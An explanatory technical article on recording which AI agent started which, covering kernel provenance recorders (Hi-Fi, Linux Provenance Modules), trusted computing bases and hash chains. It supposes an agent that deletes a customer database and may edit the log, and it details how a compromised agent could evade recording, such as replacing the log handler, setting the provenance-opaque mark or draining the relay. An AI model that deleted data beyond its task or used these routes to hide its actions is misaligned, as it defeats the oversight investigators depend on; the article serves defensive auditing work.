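# Tamper-evident records of which AI agent started which, and the components that must be trusted for them

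## Spawn records, trusted components and tamper evidence

A spawn record is a log of which running program started which other program. Operating systems have kept such records for decades, mostly so that administrators can trace an intruder from one program to the next after a break-in. The same kind of record now matters for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Many agents can also start other agents and hand them part of the work. When one of these descendants does damage, an investigator has to establish its spawn lineage, which is the chain of agents that led to it, back to the first.

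The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agents, usually owns the machines and log files that hold the spawn records, and after an accident it may want those records to show something different. The agents often have permission to write files on the same machines. An outside investigator therefore has to ask which components must work as intended for the records to be true, who could falsify them, and whether anyone else would notice.

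### How processes and agents start one another

A process is a running program, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a table of all processes. On Linux, a process starts another by asking the kernel to copy it. According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the kernel gives the copy (the child) its own memory space and process ID, and stores the caller's ID as the child's parent ID. The child then usually makes a second call that replaces the copied program with a different one. Because both steps go through the kernel, it is a natural place for a recorder, the software or hardware that captures events and writes them down.

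A recorder has to log each process when it starts and identify it by more than its process ID, because the live process table can later show the wrong parent and the kernel reuses process IDs. When a parent exits before its child, the kernel assigns the orphan a new parent, either the system's first process or the nearest living ancestor registered as a "subreaper", a role described in the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024). An investigator who reads the table afterwards finds the new parent's ID instead of the original's, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

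An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and task. When it wants a helper, the model produces text that requests one. The harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, reads the request, builds a new context containing the new task, and starts feeding that context to a model. Whether the kernel is involved depends on how the harness is built. If the harness launches the helper as a separate process, there is a fork to record. If it keeps both agents as conversations inside one process, or passes the request to a service on another machine, there may be no new process on the first machine. Conversely, an agent with access to a command line can launch a second harness. The kernel handles that as an ordinary process start, while the first harness logs only that its agent ran a command.

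Analysts turn a list of events into a history by drawing it as a graph. *SoK*, a survey of system auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, illustrates this with a web server that answers a single request. Processes, files and network connections are the nodes, and an edge leads from each process to the one that triggered it, so a reader can follow the server's processes back to the shell that launched the first of them. Analysts can trace the graph backward to find the cause of damage, or forward from a cause to find everything it affected. A log with enough information to rebuild such a graph is a provenance record.

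Some edges in a graph of agents are stronger evidence than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish edges that the harness emits, edges that a person or model infers afterwards, and edges that the agent itself declares, which they regard as the weakest. If an agent writes in its output that agent B started it, that is a declared edge. They also point out that a log can establish that a sub-agent produced a message, but never that the outcome would have differed without it. A record of which agent started which can therefore serve as evidence about responsibility for an outcome, but cannot settle it.

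### A deletion and three false records

Suppose a person gives a task to agent A. A starts B and C, B starts D, and D deletes a customer database. A correct log has four lines:

1. A started B.
2. A started C.
3. B started D.
4. D deleted the customer database.

An investigator reads backward from line 4 to D, from D to B, and from B to A. Three falsifications would spoil this:

- **D is missing.** The log contains no agent D. B appears to have had no children, and the deletion either has no author or carries another agent's name.
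- **D has the wrong parent.** Line 3 reads "C started D". The graph is still well formed, and suspicion moves to C and to whoever wrote C's instructions.
- **The end is gone.** The log stops after line 2. Every remaining line is true, and the whole looks like a run that finished before anything went wrong.

The agents themselves are the most immediate threat to the log. If the harness writes it as an ordinary file under the same user account that runs the agents' commands, D can edit it from the command line it used for the deletion. An intruder with root, the account with full rights over the machine, can rewrite any local file, stop or replace the recorder, and often load code into the kernel.

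The operator's staff legitimately have root access. They also hold the backups, the cryptographic keys and the harness's configuration, so they can set the recorder to skip certain events before a run or rewrite all the records afterwards. They also have the clearest motive to tamper. Lyle and Martin's *Trusted Computing and Provenance* makes a similar point about scientific computing, where the researcher may have reasons to falsify data and "many unseen administrators" run the remote machines.

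The cloud provider controls the layer of software on which the operator's kernel runs, so it can in principle alter that machine's memory and disks without having an account on it. The hardware maker designs the processor and any security chip, and a flaw or back door in either undermines whatever relies on it. Neither the cloud provider nor the hardware maker has much reason to care about D. They matter when a recorder's guarantees depend on their products, or when the operator and the cloud provider are the same company.

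### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as the hardware, firmware and software critical to protection, designed so that nothing outside it need be trusted. For a spawn record, the TCB is every component whose failure or dishonesty could make the record false without anyone noticing. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee depends on the component, whether or not the component deserves trust. For a plain log file written by a harness, the TCB includes the harness, the kernel, every program and person with root access, the cloud provider's software and the hardware. It may also include D, if D runs under the harness's account. According to the same criteria, confidence in a TCB falls as the amount of code in it grows.

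The standard for judging the core of a TCB comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run any program they chose, which is roughly the position of a misbehaving agent with a command line. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the reference monitor.

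The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that the attacker can alter is worthless. It must always be invoked, and any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can justify claiming that it meets the other requirements. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to that program's own memory, but suspended the check for most of the operating system's supervisor, which did work on the user's behalf. Treating the supervisor as part of the mechanism did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. Failed attacks could not have established the system's security either, because in the panel's view they show only that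 its security is unknown.

Anderson was concerned with granting access, and the idea was not applied to record-keeping in this form until 2010. That year, McDaniel, Butler and colleagues observed in *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance* that existing provenance systems largely assumed the recording instrument was trustworthy. Their designers took it for granted that the monitored machine was uncompromised and would report its own history accurately. McDaniel and colleagues considered this reasonable only in the most restricted environments, and only for a short time. They proposed a "provenance monitor" that mediates all provenance-relevant operations, is separate from the programs whose work it records, and is simple to verify. They considered placing it in the kernel, or off the main processor in a secure coprocessor or an intelligent disk. The paper was a position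 paper on a project a few months old, so it set a standard without showing that it could be met.

They also left open which operations count as provenance-relevant, "whatever these may be for a given application". If B starts D inside a single harness process, the start of D is the operation that matters most, but a monitor in the kernel has no event to mediate. Inam and colleagues judge that recorders attached to the kernel's security interface, the checkpoints where Linux consults a security module, satisfy all of Anderson's demands but offer little insight into what the recorded activity meant. A harness is an application, and they rate recorders inside applications as offering a great deal of insight but as neither complete nor tamper-proof.

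### Tamper-proof, tamper-evident and true

Nobody can change a tamper-proof record, whereas changing a tamper-evident record leaves a detectable sign. Both terms are relative to a particular party, since a file may be tamper-proof against D but not against an administrator. Tamper-proof storage is hard to achieve against an operator who owns the disks, so tamper evidence is often the realistic aim. It requires someone to check the record and something to check it against. Few recorders for agents seem to offer even this. Wang and colleagues, in a corpus of 71 works that they describe as curated and not exhaustive, found no report of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Anyone relying on a trace from such a system has to trust the party that holds it.

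Much confusion comes from treating a "secure log" as having one property when it may have any of four.

- **Completeness**: every relevant event has a record. If D started through a route that the recorder does not cover, the log is incomplete from the outset, even if nobody ever touches it.
- **Integrity**: the records are as the recorder wrote them. Changing B to C in line 3 destroys it, and so does cutting off the end.
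- **Authenticity**: the records come from the recorder that they name as their source, and not from D or an intruder imitating it.
- **Truth of content**: what the records state did happen. A faulty harness can write "C started D" and store it perfectly, and the result has integrity and authenticity and is false.

For documents that move between organisations, McDaniel and colleagues guaranteed only that a check would expose any document whose record had no "plausible history", meaning no history that honest recording could have produced. The record "C started D" passes that check because C could have started D. Showing that C did not start D takes evidence from outside the record.

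### A hash chain, and who can rebuild it

Three cryptographic tools help with integrity and authenticity. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value. A message authentication code is a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can both check the code and produce it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

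A hash chain links records by hashing each one together with the value before it. If *r* is a record, *h* its value and ‖ means "joined to", then

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ).

In a toy example, agents A, B, C and D are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "A started B" becomes 12. The function puts the previous value in front of the record by multiplying that value by 100 and adding the record. It then squares the result and keeps the remainder after division by 997.

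| Record | Code | Joined to previous value | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A started B | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| A started C | 13 | 14,413 | 646 |
| B started D | 24 | 64,624 | 857 |

The deletion would be a fourth link, made in the same way. The toy function has only 997 possible values, so it is useless for security. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose values are 256 bits long.

If D changes the third record to "C started D" (code 34) but leaves the stored value alone, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 328 instead of the logged 857 and knows that something is wrong. If the second record is changed to "B started C" instead, its value becomes 873 and the third record's value becomes 254. To hide a change to one record, an intruder must therefore recalculate its value and every later one.

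This does not stop a keeper who holds the whole log, because the hash function is public and the calculation takes an instant. The operator's staff can write "C started D", put 328 beside it, and hand over a chain in which every link is correct. They can also cut off the end without calculating anything, since a log that stops at 646 is already a valid chain. Adding authentication codes or signatures doesn't help if the keeper has the key, because the keeper can produce new ones for the false version.

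A keeper who rewrites the log can be caught if there is a copy of the last value that the keeper cannot change. If an outsider noted 857 on the day, the staff would need a different log that also ends in 857, and with a real hash function they could not find one. Lyle and Martin describe this arrangement in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements of software and signs statements about them. In their worked example, the machine keeps a log of three programs it loaded at start-up, while the chip holds the final chain value in a register that software can extend but not erase. A checker obtains a signed copy of that value, replays the log entry by entry, and compares the result with the signed value, so the log can be stored on an untrusted machine.

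An outsider's copy of the value protects only the lines written before the keeper handed it over. If an outsider collects the value once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest lines. A keeper might also give different values to different outsiders, a problem that public logs built on Merkle trees, a branching form of the hash chain, try to solve. Even a prompt copy cannot supply a line that the harness never wrote. If the recorder missed the start of D, the outsider notes 646, and every later check succeeds.

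## Hi-Fi: recording process history inside the kernel

*Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) describes a Linux kernel module that logs what processes do from early in the boot until shutdown. The team wanted the record to be complete and accurate, a property they called fidelity. Two of them, Patrick McDaniel and Kevin Butler, had co-written the position paper that proposed a provenance monitor two years earlier, and the team built Hi-Fi with that standard in mind.

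The Hi-Fi paper illustrates the need for fidelity with a hypothetical administrator, Alice, whose web server is infected by a worm. The worm alters a program file and starts a background process that contacts the attacker's server. Alice notices the connections, traces the process back to the compromised part of the web server, and then follows the record forward to find everything else the worm did. She needs a record of processes as well as files, because the background process matters only as a descendant of the compromised one. Tracing agent D back to agent A is the same kind of search.

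### Hooks instead of system calls

A program makes a system call to ask the kernel for a service, such as opening a file. Several earlier recorders intercepted these calls. PASSv2 handled ten of them, and Forensix about seventy-five. Pohly and colleagues rejected this method because the kernel does not use system calls for its own work, so intercepting them misses what the kernel does itself. For example, when a process runs a PHP script, the kernel starts the script's interpreter, and a log of system calls does not include that step.

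Interception can also get the details wrong. A process names a file to the kernel as text in its own memory. The interceptor reads the text, and the kernel reads it again a moment later, by which time another thread may have changed it. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) gave this kind of race as one reason for putting security checks deeper in the kernel. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework places hooks in the kernel's code just before each access to an internal object, such as a file or a socket. At a hook, the kernel has already translated the name into its own data structure, and it passes that structure to a function supplied by the security module. An ordinary security module uses the call to allow or refuse the access, whereas Hi-Fi uses it to write a log entry.

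Wright and colleagues designed the hooks for access control, not auditing. If the kernel's ordinary permission checks refuse a request, the kernel usually does not call the module, so Hi-Fi misses many failed attempts. Because a hook runs before the access, an operation that fails afterwards could also leave an entry that looks like a success.

Coverage also depends on which hooks the recorder uses. Hi-Fi writes entries at 25 hooks, out of about 170 according to *Linux Provenance Modules* (Bates, Butler and Moyer, 2014). None of the 25 covers one process attaching to another as a debugger, which can let the first process make the second act on its behalf. An agent that took over a sibling this way could have its actions recorded as the sibling's. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* describes saBPF, a later system that collects audit data at the same hooks, using small programs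 that the kernel can run safely.

### One process start, from the hook to the disk

Suppose agents B and D run as separate processes and B starts D. Hi-Fi records the start in five steps.

1. B asks the kernel to copy it. The kernel prepares a new credential structure, the object that holds a process's user and group rights, and calls Hi-Fi's function at the hook for that event.
2. The function gives the structure a small number, which the authors call a provid, and writes an entry.
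3. The copy asks the kernel to replace its program with D's. At the hooks for running a program, Hi-Fi records the actor's number, the identity of the program file, and the full arguments and environment variables.
4. Both entries go into a relay, a ring of memory buffers that the kernel presents to ordinary programs as a file.
5. The handler, an ordinary program outside the kernel, reads that file and stores the entries.

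In the experiments, the handler copied the entries to a local disk. An administrator can substitute another program, such as a short script that sends them to a storage server. Leaving storage and analysis to the handler keeps complicated code out of the kernel, which helps with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, by Bates, Tian and colleagues, puts the original code base at 1,566 lines. But that code shares memory with the rest of the kernel, so the guarantee depends on the whole kernel.

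Hi-Fi identifies actors by their credentials because the LSM hooks receive a credential structure instead of a process ID. A process ID also could not represent the kernel when it acts without any process. The kernel creates a new credential structure at every fork and whenever a process gains new rights, as when the password program becomes root. One process can therefore appear under several credential numbers, and anyone reading the log has to link them.

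The printed excerpts have no separate line for a fork, so the reader must infer one from a change of number. The excerpt below comes from a test in which an intruder used a remote shell to read the file of password hashes. The numbers are hexadecimal.

| Actor | Event |
|---|---|
| 744 | runs the shell |
| 744 | sends data through socket 173 |
| 744 | receives data from an unknown host |
| 744 | sends data through socket 173 |
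| 751 | runs a program that prints the password file |
| 751 | reads the password file |
| 751 | sends data through socket 173 |

Actor 751 is the process that the shell started to print the file. The full log also records the creation and deletion of each credential structure, which lets a reader rebuild the whole process tree. These entries are necessary because Hi-Fi reuses a number after its structure is deleted, much as the kernel reuses process IDs. If a deletion entry were lost, a reader could attach later events to the wrong actor.

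Numbers also restart when a machine reboots, and logs from several machines may be stored together. Hi-Fi therefore generates a long random identifier at each boot and writes it to the log, so that a reader can tell which boot the entries that follow belong to. The identifier prevents accidental confusion but does not prove which machine or kernel produced the log. Because the identifiers are random rather than sequential, a reader also cannot tell from them whether a boot is missing.

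Hi-Fi does not record what happens inside a process. If B and D share one harness process, Hi-Fi misses the start of D, as any recorder in the kernel would, and logs only the files and connections that the harness uses.

### Gaps at start-up, at shutdown and in the handler

The kernel starts its security modules early so that they cover as much of the boot as possible. The relay cannot exist yet, because it needs file-system caches that the kernel sets up later. Hi-Fi therefore keeps its first entries in a temporary buffer, copies them into the relay when that becomes available, and frees the buffer. Hi-Fi's developers inspected the entries from this period and found that one kilobyte was enough to hold them.

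The relay also holds entries while the handler is not running. If the handler crashes, init, the system's first process, restarts it. At shutdown, the system stops its processes in no particular order, so some may outlive the handler. Hi-Fi therefore changes the shutdown script to run the handler once more after all other processes have ended, just before the system detaches its disks. In this mode the handler empties the log and exits.

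An early prototype produced a constant stream of entries on an idle machine. Each time the handler read the log, the read triggered a hook, and Hi-Fi recorded it as a new entry for the handler to read. Exempting the handler completely would have stopped the loop, but any files the handler created or moved would then have been missing from the record. Hi-Fi instead marks the handler "provenance-opaque" and ignores what an opaque process does unless it makes significant changes to the file system. The mark is an attribute on the handler's program file. Hi-Fi checks it when the program starts, and every process that the handler starts inherits it.

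This inheritance is a risk for a record of spawn lineage. According to Pohly and colleagues, Linux protects this class of attribute from malicious users, so ordinary accounts can't set the mark. But an intruder with root could probably put it on a program of their own. That program and all its descendants could then read files and open connections without appearing in the log.

### Malware on three machines

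To test the record, the researchers wrote a tool that assembled malware from a choice of exploits, delivery methods and payloads. They based the malware's behaviour on Symantec's descriptions of real Linux malware. They ran Hi-Fi on three virtual machines on one network and attacked an insecure network service on machine B from machine A. The malware then spread from B to C by itself, and afterwards they collected the logs from all three machines.

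Hi-Fi recorded some trace of every malware behaviour tested: editing start-up scripts, replacing the program that lists running processes, adding an account with root rights, opening a remote shell and sending out the password file. Each behaviour could be found by filtering the log to the attacked service and its descendants and reading what remained. In a simulation of a complete worm, Adore, the log showed the worm's whole course, including its replacement of a system logging program with a back door.

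The malware test is good evidence that the hooks capture common kinds of attack, although the researchers knew what each piece of malware did before they looked for it. None of the behaviours they describe was an attempt to disable Hi-Fi or alter its log, so the test provides little evidence about resistance to tampering.

Hi-Fi added modest overhead. Reading from a file took 14.6 microseconds on average with Hi-Fi and 13.7 without it, an increase of 6.2%, the largest for any system call. Replacing a process's program took 3.2% longer, and creating a process took no longer. Times for most other calls stayed within 1%. Compiling the Linux kernel, described in the paper as an "I/O-bound" workload, took 110 seconds instead of 107, an overhead under 3%. A benchmark that stresses the disk more heavily ran at 2,083 transactions per second with and without Hi-Fi.

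The Hi-Fi paper may understate the overhead on single system calls. It abandoned LMbench, a standard benchmark, because the results were inconsistent, and instead timed a custom test program with strace, which interrupts a process at every call and so probably inflated the baseline. When Bates and colleagues ran LMbench on an extended port of Hi-Fi, on different hardware, opening and closing a file took 42% longer. Compiling the kernel took only 2.7% longer, which agrees with the original result.

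### What survives a compromise

Pohly and colleagues claim that Hi-Fi keeps its fidelity under "any userspace compromise", meaning any attack that does not reach the kernel. The claim is reasonable for the collector, because a program outside the kernel cannot change what the hooks write, even as root, unless it uses its rights to load code into the kernel. But the entries then pass through a handler that runs as an ordinary process, and end up in storage that the administrator chooses.

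If D gains root on a machine that runs Hi-Fi, D can stop the handler and edit the setting that restarts it, or replace the handler with one that drops every entry about D. If the log is on the local disk, D can rewrite it. D could also take entries from the relay before the handler reads them, because an entry that one program reads is no longer available to later readers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *relay interface (formerly relayfs)*. If no handler is running, the buffer eventually fills, and the relay then loses either the oldest entries or the newest, depending on its mode.

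Hi-Fi would record some of this as it happened, such as the change to the handler's program file. If the original handler was still running and sending entries to another machine, that evidence might reach the other machine before the replacement took over, but the design does not guarantee it.

In their 2014 report, Butler, Bates and Moyer wrote more bluntly that Hi-Fi leaves the user-space part of its trusted computing base unprotected, and that anyone who compromises a root-owned process can subvert it. Part of the problem is that Hi-Fi uses the hooks Linux provides for security modules. Another such module, like SELinux, could have guarded the handler, because these modules can stop even root's programs from touching particular files and processes. But without an extra patch, the kernel accepted only one module at a time, and Hi-Fi was already using that slot. The 2012 claim therefore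 holds for the capture of events but not for the stored record, which is what an investigator reads.

Pohly and colleagues concede that an attacker who reaches the kernel can tamper with the collector. To protect the entries made before then, they suggest storing them on either an isolated disk that keeps old versions of its contents or write-once storage, which accepts new data but does not allow changes to existing data. Write-once storage suits provenance well because nobody has a legitimate reason to edit an entry after it is written.

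The protection covers only entries that have reached the storage. An attacker who compromises the kernel can tamper with entries still in the relay. The compromised machine can also send false entries, which the storage will keep along with the true ones. The log is therefore reliable only up to some point, which the investigator has to determine. If the attack on the kernel left an entry before it succeeded, that entry may be the best clue.

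The operator has an easier task than D because its staff build the kernel and choose the handler. Hi-Fi doesn't sign its entries or let an outsider check which kernel was running, so an operator could hand over an edited log, or one from a machine where Hi-Fi was off for part of the day. If an independent party held the write-once storage, the operator could no longer alter entries after sending them but could still leave some out.

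### Labels between machines

When B runs on one machine and asks a service on another to start D, the two machines' logs have to be joined. Hi-Fi joins them by adding a label to an optional part of each network packet's header. The label combines the sender's boot identifier with a counter. The sending machine logs the label with the process that sent the data, and the receiving machine logs it with the process that received it. Machines without Hi-Fi can still take part, but data from them appears in the log as coming from an unknown source.

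Hi-Fi does not authenticate the labels. Someone who controls the network between the machines can remove a label, which leaves the receiving machine with no link back to B. They might also substitute another label and point the investigator to a different sender. Pohly and colleagues recommend protecting the traffic separately, for example with the encryption protocol IPsec, and the later port signs its packets. They also left the sender's network address out of Hi-Fi's entries because a dishonest machine could forge it. Bates and colleagues found that they could not interpret the labels without the addresses, so they restored the addresses. In the original Hi-Fi, an investigator who finds a label missing has no address from which to start looking for B.

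## Linux Provenance Modules: naming and defending the trusted components

Hi-Fi protected the hooks that capture events but left the program that stores the events open to anyone with root. In 2015, Bates and colleagues described a successor, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), meant to protect the whole path from the hook to the stored log. LPM is a framework in which a patch adds a second set of hooks to the Linux kernel and a separate module decides what to write at each one. The module they analysed, Provmon, is an extended port of Hi-Fi. It restores network addresses and numbers the versions of each file, so that someone reading the log can tell which contents a process read.

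### Three trusted components and five goals

Bates and colleagues defined their trusted computing base as the kernel mechanisms that capture events, the user-space recorder that receives them, and the storage back-ends where the recorder puts them. Applications are outside it, even those that send the recorder statements about their own work. The definition does not include the hardware and firmware that LPM's defences rely on, although a flaw there could also make the record false.

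Bates and colleagues consider an attacker who has gained remote access to a machine and wants to remove log entries, add false ones or find actions that the log doesn't record. An attacker on the network may also forge or strip the information that links one machine's log to another's. The 2014 version of the work also included insiders with legitimate credentials, but the 2015 description mentions only remote access. An operator's administrator would be such an insider.

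Like Hi-Fi, LPM shares memory with the rest of the kernel. The team therefore assumed that the stock kernel was not built to tamper with the recording, but that an attacker might later compromise it through a user program. Under this assumption, the trusted code includes millions of lines of kernel code as well as the roughly 2,300 in Provmon. Whoever compiles the kernel must also be trusted, and in a company running AI agents that person usually works for the operator.

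The design had five goals:

1. **Complete**: the record has no gaps in its account of system activity.
2. **Tamperproof**: programs in user space cannot disable or manipulate the trusted components.
3. **Verifiable**: the code is verifiably correct, and local and remote users can check that a machine runs the recording kernel.
4. **Authenticated channel**: machines can detect forged or altered provenance information that reaches them over a network.
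5. **Attested disclosure**: the recorder checks an application before it accepts that application's own statements.

The first three adapt Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and the other two come from problems that earlier provenance systems had met.

### Recording after the permission check

LPM places a hook directly after each LSM authorisation hook, for a total of more than 170 hooks. In the 2014 count, 30 of these cover operations on processes and 5 cover running a program.

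When agent D tries to open the customer database file, the kernel finds the file, checks for errors and applies the ordinary Unix permissions. The active security module, such as SELinux, then decides whether to allow the access. If it does, the kernel calls LPM, the provenance module writes its entry, and D gets the file. Because LPM runs after the last permission check, the log cannot show a refused access as a successful one.

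Bates and colleagues considered running the recorder as a second LSM module instead, using an experimental patch that allowed several modules at once. They rejected this because there was no standard way to resolve conflicting decisions between modules. The recorder would also have written its entries while another module could still refuse the request.

However, as with Hi-Fi, an authorised operation can still fail. In 2014, Bates and colleagues reproduced the kernel function that lists a directory, with LPM's hook in place. After the hook, the function must still obtain a lock and check that the directory has not been deleted, and either step can fail. The log would then contain a read that never took place. Similarly, if the kernel ran out of some resource after the hook while copying a process, the log could contain an agent that never ran.

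Because of this order, LPM records no refused attempts. If D tried forty files before finding one it could open, the log would contain only the last. In the team's view, refusals do not describe processed data and belong in the security module's own log. SELinux does log what it refuses, but a request that fails the ordinary permission checks reaches neither log, so an investigator needs another source to learn of those attempts.

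### Completeness inherited from LSM

Bates and colleagues relied on other researchers' work on LSM instead of verifying LPM independently. They argued that this work had shown that an LSM hook precedes every security-sensitive operation on certain kernel objects. Since LPM has a hook behind each of those LSM hooks, it can observe the same operations. As part of the work on LSM, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang built tools to check the hooks' placement, described in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002). They noted that placement inside the kernel is harder to verify than the interception of system calls.

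The inherited result does not quite cover spawn records, because it applies to files and their metadata, file systems, network buffers, messages, message queues, semaphores and shared memory, but not to processes. The omission may be harmless, since LPM has hooks for process operations and Linux creates processes in one part of its code. But the result does not establish that every process start passes through a hook.

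The earlier analyses also concerned access control. Georget and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control Systems in Linux* and noted that nobody had examined whether systems built on the hooks could track all flows of information. The developers of a later recorder, CamFlow, took the resulting work as evidence that the hooks may miss some flows, and patched LSM to address this. CamFlow (2021) still distributed a version of those changes as a separate patch. A missed flow would be more likely to hide that C had passed instructions to D than to hide that D had started.

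Finally, a hook produces an entry only if the module writes one. Hi-Fi left most hooks unused, and Bates and colleagues did not report how many Provmon uses. Another module, Provenance Walls, records only events that involve SELinux labels chosen by an administrator, which cut storage by up to 74% in the 2014 tests. The administrator's choice of labels therefore determines which agents leave a record.

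### Refusing an operation that LPM cannot record

An LPM hook that cannot create its entry, for example because the kernel is out of memory, is supposed to return an error, and the kernel then refuses the operation. LPM's developers had considered giving hooks no return value so that they could observe without interfering, but a system call could then go ahead without an entry and leave a gap in the history. Returning an error is attractive for spawn records because D does not start if LPM cannot record its start.

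According to Bates and colleagues, the rule protects the record against denial of service. If an attacker exhausts the machine's resources, the kernel refuses all operations and the machine stops, but the log remains accurate. They report no experiment that tests this. Their evaluation covers speed, storage, queries and network throughput, but no test stops the recorder, fills the buffer or uses up the disk.

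There are reasons to doubt the claim. A hook finishes before its entry is safely stored. Like Hi-Fi, LPM sends entries to user space through a relay, which can lose entries when it is full. The code printed in 2014 also breaks the rule. The directory function ignores the value that LPM's hook returns, and a function in Provenance Walls, which records messages between processes, writes to the relay and returns success without checking whether the write worked. The 2015 code may have fixed both problems.

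The team's measurements suggest that the relay would be easy to fill. With Provmon running, a request for a file's details took 2.8 microseconds and produced three entries, so a single process repeating that request would generate about a million entries a second. The recorder that only compresses entries handled up to 400,000 a second, and the one that builds a searchable graph in memory handled over 150,000, though these observed rates may not be the recorders' limits. Bates and colleagues did not explain what happens to surplus entries. The relay might drop them, which would keep the machine running but leave a gap in the log, or a full relay might make the hooks fail, which would let D halt the machine with a short loop.

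### Guarding the boot, the kernel and the recorder

LPM protects its trusted components mainly with existing tools. In measured boot, each component, beginning with the firmware, measures the next before running it, and the TPM stores the measurements and can sign them for remote parties. Intel's Trusted Boot, according to the LPM team, also prevents the machine from starting with a modified BIOS, boot loader or kernel. Once the kernel is running, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes each program, including the recorder, before it starts. Together these tools can reveal that an intruder has substituted a kernel without LPM's hooks, but only if someone requests the signed measurements and knows which values to expect.

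SELinux protects the running kernel by enforcing a central policy that applies even to root's processes. In 2014, Bates and colleagues specified that this policy must prevent programs from loading or removing kernel modules, so that an attacker with root still cannot change kernel memory. SELinux can run alongside LPM because LPM uses separate hooks, which leave free the security-module slot that Hi-Fi occupied.

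Another SELinux policy module, 135 lines long, protects the recorder and its storage. It gives the recorder and its files their own labels, so the policy can allow only the recorder to write to the log. If D gained root, SELinux would still stop it from editing the log.

The part of the 2014 module that Bates and colleagues printed marks the recorder as "permissive", a setting under which SELinux reports a program's policy violations but does not stop them. The log would still be closed to other programs, but SELinux would not restrict an attacker who took over the recorder. Developers often use this setting while writing a policy, and the 2015 paper does not mention whether the team had removed it.

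The 2014 recorder had only 143 lines of code, so the team thought an exploitable bug was unlikely. By 2015 an administrator could store records in compressed files, the in-memory graph, PostgreSQL or Neo4j. Because the storage back-ends belong to the trusted computing base, choosing PostgreSQL adds an entire database server to it. PostgreSQL was also the only option that had problems with the SELinux policy. The team fixed them with a tool that writes rules permitting whatever SELinux has blocked.

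Bates and colleagues conclude that an attacker could disable LPM only by rebooting into a different kernel. This is plausible for an attacker who has root but cannot bypass the SELinux policy. Someone who exploited a bug in the running kernel could disable both SELinux and LPM without changing the boot measurements. The paper's assumptions allow for such a compromise, but its conclusion does not account for it.

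LPM also does not protect the log from the operator. Staff who write the SELinux policy can give themselves access to the log, and anyone with the disk can edit it on another machine. LPM does not sign stored entries or link them in a hash chain. In 2014, Bates and colleagues argued that such cryptography was unnecessary where it was reasonable to include the recorder in the trusted computing base. That is defensible when the threat is an intruder, but an outsider who receives the log from the operator has nothing to check it against. Attestation could show that the right kernel and recorder had started, but not that the file the outsider received is the one they wrote.

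### Signed packets between machines

When B asks a service on another machine to start D, LPM links the two machines' logs with a digital signature, where Hi-Fi used an unauthenticated label. The sending kernel signs each packet's contents and the parts of its header that do not change in transit, then puts the signature in the optional header field that Hi-Fi used. The receiving kernel checks the signature against a list of public keys before any other software handles the packet, and drops the packet if the check fails. Applications never see the signature, so D cannot interfere with it from user space.

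Linux Provenance Modules uses signatures rather than message authentication codes. The codes are faster, but two machines share each key, so a third party could not tell which of them had sent a message. A signature identifies the sending machine, though the investigator still needs that machine's log to identify the agent. The scheme also assumes a public key infrastructure, a system for publishing each machine's key. Whoever runs it must also be trusted, because they could register a false machine.

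LPM machines can exchange packets with ordinary machines, which do not sign theirs. An attacker who removed the signature from B's packet might therefore make it look as if it came from an ordinary machine. Bates and colleagues describe no rule to prevent this, such as rejecting unsigned packets from machines known to run LPM.

Signing packets cut throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second in a test over a single machine's internal network connection. Using one signature for every ten packets raised it to about 1,600. An administrator can go back to Hi-Fi's labels, which add almost no overhead but lack the protection that signing provides. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CamFlow, left packet integrity to protocols such as IPsec because cryptographic protection inside the recorder tended to cause compatibility problems.

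### Statements from applications

If B starts D inside a single harness process, the kernel has no process start to record. LPM offers a partial remedy called disclosed provenance, in which an application sends its own account of events to the recorder. The team's example was a modified version of the image tool ImageMagick. When one run converts two PNG files to JPEG, the kernel can record only that a process read two files and wrote two files, so each output has to be treated as depending on both inputs. The modified ImageMagick sends a message that links each input to its own output. A harness could send a similar message when B starts D.

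The application sends its statement over a local socket. The recorder finds the process ID at the other end, uses it to look up the path of the program file, and finds that file in IMA's list of measurements. It accepts the statement only if the hash listed there matches a known good value.

The hash describes the program file as it was when the kernel loaded it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the application afterwards can forge statements. A hostile program might also be able to send a false statement and then replace itself with the trusted program before the recorder looks up the path. If a harness is written in Python, the program file behind its process is the Python interpreter, so the check as described would approve the interpreter whatever script it was running.

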